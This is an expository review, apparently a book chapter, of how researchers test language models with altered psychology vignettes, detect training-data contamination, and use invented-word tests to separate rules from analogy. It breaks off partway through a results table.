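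The last alteration turned a story about deadly pills into one about a box that makes a sound when certain objects are on it. In the story, a green and a yellow object together set off the box. GPT-3 said that the box would not have made a sound without the yellow object, but then said that the green object alone would set it off. These answers contradict each other, so the failure is clear without comparing them to human answers.

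Four failures out of four are not an estimate of how often GPT-3 fails, because Binz and Schulz designed these items to confuse it.

### Tasks generated trial by trial

When a program generates thousands of versions of a task, a model gains little from having memorised any one of them. Binz and Schulz gave GPT-3 over 13,000 choices between two gambles and measured its regret, which is the expected payoff of the better gamble minus that of the chosen one. Someone who takes a certain $3,000 over an 80 per cent chance of $4,000 has a regret of 0.8 × 4,000 − 3,000 = $200. GPT-3 did better than chance but worse than people. Its three smaller versions did no better than chance.

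GPT-3 also showed three of six biases identified by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. It chose the 80 per cent chance of winning $4,000 with a probability of 0.28, but when the same sums were losses it chose the gamble with a probability of 0.69. People reverse their preference in the same way. But Binz and Schulz tested for these biases with Kahneman and Tversky's own problems, so GPT-3's training data may have included discussions of them, as with the Linda problem.

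In the horizon task, a player sees four results from two slot machines and then makes either one choice or six. With six choices to come, it helps to try the less familiar machine early, because there is time to use what one learns, and people do this. GPT-3 did better than people on average (a regret of 2.72 against 3.24), but the average doesn't show that it explored differently. The number of choices to come did not affect how often it tried the less familiar machine, and it tended to pick the one it had seen more of. Binz and Schulz suspect that this tendency partly comes from training on text, where a phrase that has just occurred is likely to occur again.

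Another task tested whether GPT-3 plans. A player picks one of two spaceships, each of which flies to its usual planet 70 per cent of the time and to the other ship's usual planet 30 per cent. Suppose a ship lands on the less likely planet and the player finds treasure there. A player acting from habit would take the same ship again, while a player who plans would switch to the other ship, because it usually flies to the planet with the treasure. GPT-3 tended to switch. Yet it had given the hasty answer to the bat-and-ball problem, so neither result reliably shows whether it deliberates in general.

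The causal task used wine casks that may contain three substances, A, B and C. Participants see 20 casks, learn what causes what, and then predict how many new casks will contain C. The right prediction depends on the causal story and on how B got into the cask:

| | B is found in the cask | Someone adds B |
|---|---|---|
| A causes both B and C | C is more likely | C is no more likely |
| B causes A, and A causes C | C is more likely | C is more likely |

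In the upper row, finding B is evidence of A, which would also produce C, but adding B by hand is no evidence of A. GPT-3 made this distinction, but it made identical predictions for the lower row, where the distinction is wrong. Its good answers in the upper row therefore didn't come from the causal relations described in the vignette, and Binz and Schulz call them probably accidental. Testing the upper row alone would have suggested that GPT-3 understood causes.

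### What Sam believes about the bag

The best-known dispute over altered vignettes concerns false beliefs. To test whether children understand that someone can believe something untrue, psychologists tell them short stories. In one such story, a bag full of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam finds the bag, cannot see inside it and reads the label. A child who understands false beliefs will say that Sam expects chocolate.

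In February 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5, an improved GPT-3, solved over 90 per cent of such stories, about as many as nine-year-olds do. He suggested that an understanding of other minds might have emerged from training on language. Within weeks another psychologist, Tomer Ullman, responded by making small changes to the stories. In one, the bag is made of transparent plastic, so Sam can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 still predicted that she would expect chocolate.

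Ullman argued that such failures should outweigh the average score. Suppose a machine correctly answers 100 questions like "5 × 5" but fails to multiply two three-digit numbers. Its average is about 99 per cent, but the failure is better evidence about whether it has learned to multiply or only memorised the small products.

Kosinski's final version, published in 2024, used stricter scoring. Each of the 40 tasks came in eight versions, including some where the character's belief is true and some with the contents swapped. A model had to get all eight right to solve the task. GPT-3.5 now solved 20 per cent of the tasks, and GPT-4 solved 75 per cent, about as many as six-year-olds.

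Much of the fall from over 90 per cent to 20 may come from the scoring, which requires a model to get all eight versions of a task right. A model that gets each version right 82 per cent of the time, with errors at random, would get all eight right in 0.82⁸ ≈ 0.20 of the tasks. By the same calculation, GPT-4's 75 per cent would correspond to about 96.5 per cent on single versions. The all-or-nothing score rightly penalises a model that answers "chocolate" just because the word is on the label, but it also penalises a model that has learned the rule and makes occasional errors.

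The models in this dispute date from 2022 and 2023, so their errors don't show how current models handle a transparent bag. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, still cite the transparent container to support their broader claim that language models generalise what they have learned to similar strings of tokens, not to similar meanings.

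### Thirty moral scenarios, reworded

Schröder and colleagues tested this claim on moral judgement, where models had seemed especially close to people. In 2023 Danica Dillion and her co-authors had found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 actions and people's ratings. Schröder and colleagues took 30 of these actions and made small wording changes, sometimes of a single letter, that greatly altered the meaning. They recruited 400 people, dropped 26 who failed an attention check, and randomly assigned each of the others to rate either the original or the reworded items from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). The models rated each item ten times. The table shows the average ratings before and after the change.

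| | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the beard off a local elder to shame / shave him | −2.9 → 0.5 | −3.9 → −3.8 |
| Worked on a campaign to release wrongfully / rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.6 → −1.4 | 3.9 → 3.8 |
| Found an expensive briefcase and tried to locate its owner / its key | 3.4 → −0.5 | 3.6 → 3.7 |
| Set traps to kill stray cats / rats | −2.8 → 1.2 | −4.0 → −1.6 |
| Drove an hour / a second out of their way to pick up a friend | 3.1 → 3.0 | 3.8 → 3.8 |

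In eight of the 30 scenarios, people's average rating crossed from unethical to ethical or the other way. GPT-4o-mini's did so in none.

The study included GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, and Centaur, which is the same Llama model further trained on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. The first two columns give the correlation between each model's responses and people's.

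| | With people, original items | With people, reworded items | Original with reworded ratings | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | 0.54 | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 1.25 |

The correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 show only that the models can sort good actions from bad. Each original action's average human rating was at least 1.9 points above or below zero, so the actions form a clearly good group and a clearly bad one. A rater who gave every good action +4 and every bad action −4 would reach about 0.99. Most of the reworded actions lie closer to the middle of the scale, where a high correlation is harder to achieve, so this must explain part of the drop.

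People also disagreed more about the reworded version in 28 of the 30 scenarios. Some of the reworded versions are odd, such as closing a lift door on "an elderly mosquito" or blocking one's wife from "leaving earth or interacting with aliens". The human average is a weak standard for such items, but it is a good one for the convicted prisoners. A model that judges it equally acceptable to free the guilty and the innocent has failed to capture the meaning of the sentence.

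The general claim about tokens and meaning goes further than these results support. A model that followed only the similarity of token strings would hardly have changed its ratings, and only GPT-4o-mini comes near that. Llama and Centaur changed theirs by about half as much as people did. This resembles the effect of "not" in Zhou and colleagues' prompts, where the models' responses changed, but not enough. With only 30 items, Schröder and colleagues could not show that the correlation between original and reworded ratings was reliably higher for Llama and Centaur than for people, although a second test did find that the rewording affected these models differently from people.

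### From a failed variant to a missing rule

Critics who use altered items usually have an argument like this in mind:

1. Anyone who knows the rule answers every variant correctly.
2. The model answers a variant wrongly.
3. Therefore the model doesn't know the rule.

The argument is valid, but its first premise is false as stated, because people also fail variants of problems they can solve. Some items are hard for everybody. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compares people and models on 160 problems about finding the best explanation. On problems that at least three quarters of the models failed, people scored 48.7 per cent, about what guessing would give. On problems that at least three quarters of the models solved, people scored 84.6 per cent. A researcher who had tested only models on the hard items might have mistaken a weakness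 that people share for one specific to models.

People are also sensitive to wording that shouldn't matter. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reports that when questions about values were reworded, people gave the same answer about 85 per cent of the time, while eight of the nine models did so every time. People would therefore fail a test of holding a value that required perfect consistency, even though those eight models would pass it.

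A wrong answer can also be a slip or a failure to understand the question. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains this using the old distinction between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, its expression on a particular occasion. A child may fail a false-belief test because the wording confuses her, and a base model may fail one only because it cannot answer in the required format. Test conditions are often unequal too, since people may get instructions and practice trials that models don't.

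The second premise fails when the altered item has no clear right answer, as with the bat that costs more than itself, because the model's reply is then not clearly wrong.

Failing an altered vignette can still be evidence, though not proof, that a system only remembers the original. Suppose someone who knows the rule gets an altered item wrong 5 per cent of the time, and a system that only remembers the original gets it wrong 90 per cent of the time. A failure is then 0.90 / 0.05 = 18 times as likely from the system as from the person who knows the rule. If the item is so confusing that 40 per cent of people who know the rule get it wrong, the ratio falls to 0.90 / 0.40 = 2.25, and the failure is only weak evidence. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how often people who know the rule fail the same item, which researchers can measure only with a human control group.

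The kind of error can also help show whether a model is recalling an answer. A memorised answer should reappear where it no longer fits, as "chocolate" did for the transparent bag, while an error from confusion is not especially likely to match the original answer. GPT-3's answer of 0.2 for the black cab differed from its answer to the original cab problem, so it looks more like confusion than recall.

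A fair alteration therefore has to produce an item that people understand and mostly agree about. Schröder and colleagues sensibly warned both people and models that some behaviours would seem bizarre and that surprising words were not errors, which makes it harder to excuse a model for reading "shave" as a misprint of "shame". But their design lacks equally small changes that leave the meaning alone. Without these, a model that reacts to any unfamiliar wording can look as if it reacts to meaning, which is why Kletz and colleagues included "very happy" in their negation test. Researchers also need to decide on the right answer before running the model, and to choose items without looking at which ones it fails.

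Many vignettes have no right answer, so people's responses are the only standard for judging models. *CogGym* (2026) collects 258 human experiments from 100 papers, and the papers reported accuracy for only 11 of them. It finds that the fit between models and people can differ greatly even between experiments from the same paper, so a close match on one vignette is weak evidence of a match on a related one.

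### Close variants and current models

The models of late 2026 are far better at simple questions than GPT-3 was, but they aren't perfectly consistent. In *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 elementary questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, each with an original and three variants that change the wording, the objects or the layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of single questions correctly, but averaged 85.8 per cent on a stricter score that requires consistent success within a family. On that score, the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4 per cent, and the weakest of the 12 models that Kelly and colleagues plot scored 18.6 per cent.

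For the best models, occasional random errors would produce most of this drop. A model that is right 97 per cent of the time gets four questions in a row right about 89 per cent of the time (0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89). If a model lacked a skill altogether, its errors would be concentrated in a few families. But the top five models succeeded at least once in every family, so their failures look more like random errors, or trouble with a particular picture or wording, than missing rules. Telling these two explanations apart requires repeating the same question, because a random error should not recur every time.

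These figures also understate how reliable the models are on simple questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries. 73 per cent of the wrong answers came from visual perception, which a written vignette doesn't test.

### The facsimile problem

Consistent and correct answers don't show how a model arrived at them. In a 2026 roadmap in *Nature*, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and co-authors including May discuss this for moral judgement as the facsimile problem, in which a model may produce what looks like moral reasoning by imitating the moral discussions in its training text. In May's terms, moral performance is producing morally appropriate answers, and moral competence is producing them because of the morally relevant considerations.

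Haas and colleagues propose both adversarial evaluations, which try to expose imitation, and confirmatory ones, which look for positive signs of competence. They suggest that some adversarial cases should be unlike anything in the training text. One example is a case of artificial insemination that complicates the relationships within a family. Such a case may share much of its vocabulary with discussions of incest but lack the facts that make incest wrong. A model that relies on resemblance is likely to condemn it for the wrong reason.

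Other tests vary the details of a single scenario, some morally relevant and some not. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but usually not when the lie protects a surprise party, so a competent judge should change the verdict when that detail is added. Moving the lie from a Monday to a Tuesday should not change the verdict. The roadmap also recommends changing the question's format, because models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words.

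How far such tests can solve the facsimile problem depends on what competence means. If it means giving answers that depend only on the relevant considerations, then a wide enough range of variants can establish it, and a perfect facsimile would be competent. If competence also requires a certain kind of process inside the model, no set of answers can show whether the model has it. May's definition seems closer to the first view, although "because of" can be read in many ways.

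Moral vignettes don't test whether a model can pick out the relevant facts. Hendy, Yanik Guyot and colleagues criticise moral tests for relying too much on prepackaged scenarios. Whoever writes a vignette has already selected the few facts that matter, whereas a doctor allocating a transplant organ has to find them among many that don't.

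## Test items that were in the training data

A model's training data may include a classic vignette and much discussion of it. Contamination is the presence of test items, their answers or close copies in the training data. The table shows its several degrees for the bat-and-ball problem.

| The training text contains | What a model could do without any arithmetic |
|---|---|
| The question alone | Continue its wording, but not answer it |
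| The question with its answer | Answer $0.05 |
| A paraphrase, with two other objects at the same prices | Answer $0.05 because the questions look alike |
| A discussion of the experiment | Answer $0.05, or make the popular mistake and answer $0.10 |
| The answers that participants gave | Give each answer about as often as people do |

The bat-and-ball problem belongs to the Cognitive Reflection Test, a handful of questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) explain in *LogProber* why such tests are especially vulnerable to contamination from training data. The questions are few and short, and researchers and forum users have repeated each one so often that most language models have memorised it.

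As with the Linda problem, published accounts of a test report the usual mistake as well as the correct answer, so a model can reproduce either from memory. Sometimes the instructions alone reveal which result the researcher expects. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) took the instructions from 576 studies that simulate people with language models and asked six recent models what each study was about. The models recognised the study's purpose in 65.2 per cent of cases. Some purposes must be easy to guess without having read about the study, but a model that knows the purpose can produce the expected result whether it guessed the purpose or remembered it.

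### How researchers look for contamination

One way to test whether an item was in the training data is to give the model part of it and check whether the model supplies the rest. If the model completes an unusual sentence word for word, that sentence was almost certainly in the data. A failure is weaker evidence, because the model may have memorised the item imperfectly or been trained only on a paraphrase.

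LogProber, a method from Yax and colleagues, uses only the probabilities that a model gives to the words of a question. It adds up their surprisal token by token. In a familiar text, later tokens soon become almost certain, so the total stops growing, while in an unfamiliar text it keeps rising. LogProber turns the shape of this curve into a score, and a score below 1 suggests that the question was in the training data. For Llama 1, a 2023 model from Meta, the classic questions of the Cognitive Reflection Test scored −0.40 on average, while newly written equivalents published after the model's training scored 2.64.

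Yax and colleagues chose to look at the question because a confident answer proves little. Many models will continue "17817817817817" correctly, although hardly any training text can contain that puzzle. But their own experiments also show what this choice costs. They trained Llama further on the new questions in three ways:

| Llama learned to predict | Accuracy | LogProber |
|---|---|---|
| The question and the answer | high | detects contamination |
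| The question only | no better than before | detects contamination |
| The answer, when given the question | high | detects nothing |

A model can therefore have memorised an answer without showing any familiarity with the question, and the reverse is also possible, so a clean result does not rule out memorised answers. *Centaur* (2024), the paper that introduced the model of that name, applied an earlier version of LogProber to its collection of psychology experiments and found no evidence of contamination. The check covered each prompt only up to the first human choice, and it could not have detected that a model had been trained on differently worded accounts of how people behave in such experiments.

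If the training text is public, researchers can search it for test items. Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, did this for five sets of passages with human reading times. Larger models had predicted these times less well than smaller ones, and one suspected reason was that they had memorised the passages. The researchers looked for the longest sequence of tokens that each passage shared with two training collections, one of about 300 billion tokens and one of 8.7 billion. Only one set, Provo, had passages that appeared in full in the training collections, most of them fewer than ten times.

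They then trained three small models on text that shared no more than 11 consecutive tokens with any passage. The larger models still fitted the reading times less well in all five collections. When Oh and colleagues trained the models on the passages, the difference grew, so serious contamination would have exaggerated the effect but not caused it. Oh and Linzen do think large models predict words better than readers do partly because they remember training examples well, but those examples need not include the test passages. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that the search cannot find paraphrases, and developers of commercial models don't publish their training text.

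Searching the web for test items misses a lot of memorisation. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) compared a web search with signs of memorisation in the behaviour of six models on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. In science and mathematics, the search gave a figure about 38 percentage points lower than the behavioural signs did. According to the study, rewording a question stops a model from relying on word-for-word memory, but only new material can expose memory spread over many related texts.

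The last common method is to compare items published before and after a model's training cut-off, the date at which its training text ends. Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025), in *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, point out that outsiders cannot verify the cut-off date a developer reports. The old and new items may also differ in difficulty, and a new item may paraphrase an old one. Researchers do not need the reported date if they write the items themselves and test the model before publishing them, and a human control group can reveal differences in difficulty. Trott and colleagues consider entirely new items the best protection, and recommend searches and detection methods for those who must reuse old ones.

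### Four questionnaires and 21 models

Researchers also give models personality and values questionnaires, which have no correct answers. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested how well 21 models knew four of them: the Big Five Inventory (personality), the Portrait Values Questionnaire, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and the Short Dark Triad (traits such as narcissism). They gave each model five tasks:

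- Write out an item from the questionnaire's name and the item's number. A program rated how similar the result was in meaning to the original.
- Fill in the most important word of an item, such as "reserved" in "I see myself as someone who is reserved".
- Name the trait or value that an item measures.
- Say how many points each response earns. Some items are reversed, so that agreeing lowers the score.
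- Choose the response that earns a given target score.

| | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the reconstructed item | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.32 for a plain definition of the trait |
| Important word supplied | 39% | 79% | – |
| Trait named (1 is perfect) | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.2 for guessing among five traits |
| Error in scoring responses, in points | 0.44 | 0.01 | 1.60 for guessing on a five-point scale |
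| Distance from the target score, in points | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.73 for guessing on a five-point scale |

Han and colleagues conclude that contamination is strong, especially for the personality and values questionnaires. The evidence is good for GPT-5, which supplied 84 per cent of the missing words in the personality questionnaire, even though many other words would fit. It is much weaker for the average model, whose reconstructed items were no closer to the originals than a definition of the trait would be.

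The other three tasks hardly measure contamination. Anyone who knows what "reserved" and "extraversion" mean can work out, without having seen the questionnaire, that the item measures extraversion and that agreeing lowers the score. Qwen3-235B, for example, supplied only 14 per cent of the missing words in the personality questionnaire, among the lowest figures, yet it hit every target score exactly. Researchers would need to test models on newly written items to show how much memory adds to this ability.

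This ability, whatever its source, makes a model's personality harder to measure. If a model can identify which response counts as agreeable, its score may reflect what it has learned assistants should say. Han and colleagues showed that models can steer their scores when told to, but left open whether they do so unprompted.

### Do models' word ratings repeat published ones?

Psycholinguists often need to know how familiar, concrete or emotional a word seems to people, and they publish average human ratings, called norms, for thousands of words. Collecting these ratings is slow, so some researchers now ask a model for them instead. Brysbaert, Martinez and Reviriego Vasallo (2024), in *Moving beyond word frequency based on tally counting*, found that a model's familiarity ratings correlated strongly with existing human ones. Conde and colleagues report a correlation of 0.8 for familiarity,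 and 0.9 after training a model further on human ratings.

Existing word ratings were online, so a model could have memorised them. Such a model would match those ratings well but might do badly on unrated words, which are the ones researchers need a model for. Trott (2024), in *Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?*, therefore included ratings of iconicity (how far a word sounds like what it means) that came out after GPT-4's training. GPT-4's ratings agreed with these newer ones, and earlier, smaller sets of iconicity ratings did not explain the agreement.

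Martínez, Molero and colleagues (2025), in *Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions*, collected new ratings after reviewers worried that the test items might have been in the training data. Nobody had yet published norms for how positive or how exciting phrases such as "summer vacation" seem. A program picked 96 phrases for each property, spread evenly over the range of GPT-4o's estimates, so the researchers could not favour phrases on which people were likely to agree with the model. GPT-4o's estimates had a correlation with people's ratings of 0.95 for positive feeling and 0.92 for excitement.

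Martínez and colleagues say that the even spread raises these correlations, because very different phrases are easy to rank. The phrases also consist of words with published ratings, and a model could estimate the phrase ratings fairly well by combining those. So the result rules out a model that only looks up stored ratings, but not one that combines them.

GPT-4's mistakes are also evidence against copying. Conde and colleagues note that it systematically rated opposites as more similar in meaning than people do, an error that a model reciting human ratings would not have introduced. None of this tests familiarity directly. In *Updating the German Psycholinguistic Word Toolbox with AI-Generated Estimates*, Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2026) collected new familiarity ratings for 11,000 German words and report that a further-trained model's familiarity estimates predict people's word recognition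 better than word frequency does. Human familiarity ratings would probably predict recognition too, so this result doesn't show whether the model had memorised some of them. A more decisive test would be to confirm that an open model's training text contains no familiarity ratings, then compare its estimates with people's behaviour.

### Rules about dogs, shoes and parks

*Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2026; first released in 2025 under another title) provides the most detailed evidence against memorisation in vignette studies. It examines how people and models decide whether someone has broken a rule. People consider both the rule's text and its purpose, which can conflict. If a flat bans shoes to keep the floor clean, a visitor in brand-new shoes violates the text but not the purpose, while a barefoot visitor with filthy feet does the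 reverse.

Nunes and colleagues took published vignettes about four rules (no dogs in a restaurant, no vehicles in a park, no shoes indoors, no shooting of wild animals) and wrote a matching new set. The restaurant cases were as follows:

| What the case violates | Published | New |
|---|---|---|
| Text and purpose | Joe brings his unruly dog. | Vicky brings her noisy dog. |
| Text only | Derek, who is blind, brings a guide dog. | Louis, who has a disability, brings a service dog. |
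| Purpose only | Bill brings a naughty monkey. | Paula brings a squawking parrot. |
| Neither | Steve has a dinner meeting with colleagues. | Josh takes a friend to lunch. |

Each of 115 people rated all 16 cases in one set, using a seven-point scale to show how far they agreed that the person broke the rule. Four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2) did the same in 240 separate runs each. The new vignettes were not online between May 2024, the latest training cut-off among the models, and January 2025, when the researchers finished collecting responses.

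Text and purpose both affected every model's ratings, for new vignettes as well as old. Both models and people responded differently to the two sets, so the difference in the models is not necessarily a sign of contamination. A violation of the text raised people's ratings by 3.08 points in the published set and 2.78 in the new one. The effect in the models was also smaller in the new set, at 2.62 to 3.54 points compared with 3.08 to 4.2 in the published set. Nunes and colleagues had expected no difference, because they had designed the sets to match.

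This shared change is better evidence than the general agreement. A model that treated Louis as Derek under another name would have given both the same rating. Lower confidence on unfamiliar stories alone doesn't explain the change either, because the effect of purpose became stronger in the new set. However, the change in people was small (p = 0.036), and with only four rules it may depend on the wording of one or two cases.

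A follow-up with four newer, smaller models varied the instructions and reversed the rating scale. Text and purpose still affected the ratings throughout. The models' ratings correlated with people's average ratings at a median of 0.91 and a minimum of 0.775, and the correlations were higher for the new vignettes than for the published ones. By then the new vignettes were online too, so Nunes and colleagues don't claim that these models had never seen them. An item is new only for a particular model at a particular time, which is one reason *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* recommends that researchers record the model version, the training cut-off and the date of each query.

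Another pair of experiments tested whether models would reproduce a published result. People who must answer within four seconds give more weight to a rule's purpose, and people who must wait 15 seconds give more weight to its text. The models were only given a sentence about the time limit, which did not reduce their computing time. Nunes and colleagues therefore reasoned that the sentence should not affect a model that had learned the concept, while a model repeating the study should show the human pattern. The sentence did not affect GPT-4o or Llama 3.2. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini Pro reproduced part of the human pattern, and Claude 3 Opus reversed another part. Among the newer models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash changed in the same direction as people, whereas GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3 changed in other ways.

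The human-like changes, which Nunes and colleagues take as a possible sign of memorisation, could have another cause. The instructions told the models to act as participants in a study, and a model might work out how a hurried participant would answer without having been trained on the experiment. Ignoring the sentence isn't strong evidence of mastery either, because a model that is insensitive to instructions might also ignore it.

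In a final experiment, five models released by early July 2026 judged the published cases with low, medium and high reasoning effort. Three models' judgements did not change reliably with effort, and text and purpose affected the judgements of all five. These results are little evidence for or against memorisation, because a model can recall an answer without deliberating.

The main uncertainty is how much the new vignettes differed from the old ones. They keep the same rules and the same four types of case, and most of the cases have an obvious counterpart in the old set, so they count as paraphrases on the scale in the first table. The rule about vehicles in a park has also been a stock example in legal philosophy since H. L. A. Hart used it in 1958, so the training text surely contained long discussions of its wording and purpose. The experiment makes it very unlikely that the models were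 reciting stored answers, but they may still have judged each case by its resemblance to many others. A harder test would use rules on unfamiliar subjects and cases with no published counterpart. Schröder and colleagues found that models' ratings changed too little when moral scenarios were reworded, and they conclude that agreement with people has to be checked again in each new domain.

### What contamination does to a result

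A small calculation shows how contamination weakens a correct answer as evidence. Let *c* be the probability that a model has memorised the answer to an item, and *a* the probability that it would get the item right without having memorised it. Then

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) × a

Suppose *a*, the probability of answering correctly without having memorised the answer, is 0.95 for a model that has the capacity under test and 0.25 for one that guesses among four options. If neither can have memorised the answer, a correct response is 0.95 / 0.25 = 3.8 times as likely from the capable model. If *c*, the probability of having memorised the answer, is 0.5 for both, the probabilities of a correct response are 0.975 and 0.625, and the ratio falls to about 1.6. If both have certainly memorised the answer, the ratio is 1, and a correct response doesn't help distinguish the two models.

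A ratio of 1 is no evidence against the capacity either, since a student who saw the exam questions in advance may still know the subject. Critics who show that a test was contaminated remove a reason to believe the model has the capacity, but they need other evidence, such as failures on fair new items, to show that it doesn't. Contamination also doesn't always mean an inflated score. In Yax and colleagues' experiment, the model that had learned only the questions looked contaminated but scored no better as a result.

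Contamination matters most when researchers want to generalise from a model's agreement with human results. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites large replication studies in which GPT-4 reproduced 73 to 81 per cent of the main effects published in dozens of psychology experiments. Researchers who hope to replace participants in a new experiment need to know how often the model would be right about unpublished effects. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) makes the absence of training leakage a condition for generalising from the scenarios used to validate a model to new ones. If the validation scenarios were in the model's training text and the new ones are not, its agreement with people may not carry over.

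Researchers don't agree on how different an item must be to count as new. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) accepts that a minor variation on a known task may be contaminated, but notes that people's results on cognitive tests also depend heavily on what they have met before. A standard that disqualified every resemblance to past experience would disqualify human participants too. It seems fairer to require novelty only in what is being tested. For instance, a test of whether a model can apply a grammatical rule to unknown words needs new words, which researchers can guarantee by inventing them, but the surrounding sentences can be ordinary.

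## Tests with invented words and invented languages

In 1958 the psychologist Jean Berko tested whether children know rules for forming words or only the forms they have heard. She showed a child a drawing of an imaginary creature and said, "This is a wug." Then she showed two of the creatures and asked the child to finish the sentence "Now there are two ____." A child who answered "wugs" couldn't have been recalling the word, because the child had never heard it. The test works for language models too, as long as the word isn't in their training text.

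### What an invented word leaves open

Most invented words resemble real ones. "Wug" rhymes with "bug" and "rug", so a learner could form "wugs" by analogy with "bugs", without a rule about plurals. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues, 2025) used words that resemble real ones especially closely, such as "bocket", "rospital" and "sungus", which were made by changing the first consonant of a real word. People and models sometimes gave "sungi" as the plural of "sungus", evidently because of "fungi".

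A language model also doesn't read an invented word as one unknown item. It splits the word into tokens, each of which it has met many times. If "friquish" ends in the token "ish", a model can form "friquishness" just by having learned that "ness" often follows "ish". The whole word is new, but the part that decides the answer is not. (A later section describes a wug test on single tokens, which uses the choice between "a" and "an".)

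Tokenisation can also make a model look worse than it is. Pantelidou and colleagues report that BERT failed almost completely in every language they tested. BERT normally fills a blank with a single token, and no single token spells "watellites", so its failure is probably weak evidence about what it knows of plurals.

The other five models (ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4, Grok 3, DeepSeek and Mistral) did about as well as people. The test used 30 invented words and 40 native speakers for each language. People's scores ranged from 84.8 per cent in English to 95.7 per cent in Spanish, while four of the models scored 100 per cent in Spanish. In English the models did better than people, who made typing errors and sometimes wrote a real word instead, such as "computer" for "fomputer".

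Pantelidou and colleagues also asked why models do better in some languages than in others. The number of speakers predicted accuracy better than grammatical complexity did (AIC 277.9 against 290.7, where lower is better). However, the study covers only four languages, and the two explanations differ only on whether Catalan should come last, as the number of speakers predicts, or Greek, as complexity predicts. The models did worst in Catalan, but not significantly worse than in Greek. The comparison between Catalan and Spanish is more convincing evidence that the number of speakers matters, because the two languages are almost equally complex on the study's measure and the models did significantly better in Spanish.

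The researchers conclude that the models resemble human competence only superficially, but this doesn't follow from an effect of community size. Languages with more speakers usually have more training text, and a learner needs enough examples whether it forms rules or draws analogies.

### A rule model and an analogy model trained on the same words

Researchers who want to separate rules from analogy need words for which the two predict different answers. *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) takes such words from English adjectives that become nouns by adding -ity or -ness. Adjectives ending in -able nearly always take -ity ("availability"), and those ending in -ish take -ness ("selfishness"). Adjectives ending in -ive or -ous can take either, as in "sensitivity" and "manipulativeness".

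The study mainly tested GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters whose training text, the Pile, is public. Hofmann and colleagues took all the relevant pairs of adjectives and nouns from the Pile and trained two much simpler models from cognitive science on them, so all three models had learned from the same words.

The first, the Minimal Generalization Learner, compares pairs of words, finds the sounds they share, and merges these observations into increasingly general rules, such as "add -ity after -tive". Each rule gets a reliability score based on how often it holds among the words it could apply to, with a deduction for small samples. A rule that holds for 9 of 10 words therefore scores lower than one that holds for 900 of 1,000. For a new adjective, the model applies the most reliable rule that fits.

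The second, the Generalized Context Model, forms no rules. It stores every pair and compares a new adjective *w* with all the stored adjectives *x*. In simplified form, its support for -ness is

P(-ness | w) = Σ n(x) · s(w, x) over stored -ness pairs / Σ n(x) · s(w, x) over all stored pairs

Here s(w, x) is how similar the two adjectives sound, so a few very similar words can outweigh many less similar ones. The weight n(x) counts each distinct word once in the type-based version of the model, and as many times as it occurs in the Pile in the token-based version. A token here is an occurrence of a word, not one of the pieces a language model reads. The rule model also has both versions.

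The models' predictions differ for the invented adjective "pepulative". Both versions of the rule model predict -ity, because the most reliable rule that fits the word adds -ity after -tive. The type-based analogy model also predicts -ity, because adjectives in -lative have 88 nouns in -ity and only 27 in -ness. The token-based analogy model predicts -ness, because "pepulative" sounds a lot like "manipulative", and the Pile contains "manipulativeness" 1,544 times and "manipulativity" only 26 times. GPT-J also predicts -ness.

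Hofmann and colleagues tested 50 invented adjectives with each of the four endings. None of the adjectives occurs in the Pile. They used 12 different prompts and took GPT-J's choice to be the noun with the higher probability. The simple models always chose -ity after -able and -ness after -ish. GPT-J did so in 89.3 and 99.7 per cent of cases respectively. Because the simple models all made the same choices for these regular endings, the results couldn't show which of them GPT-J resembles.

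The rule model and the analogy model agreed on only 54 per cent of the adjectives ending in -ive and -ous. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each simple model made the same choice as GPT-J. The last two columns compare all the models with the majority choice of 22 native speakers.

| | GPT-J's choices, -ive | GPT-J's choices, -ous | People's choices, -ive | People's choices, -ous |
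|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, types | 65.8 | 65.7 | 72 | 56 |
| Rules, tokens | 66.2 | 61.3 | 68 | 52 |
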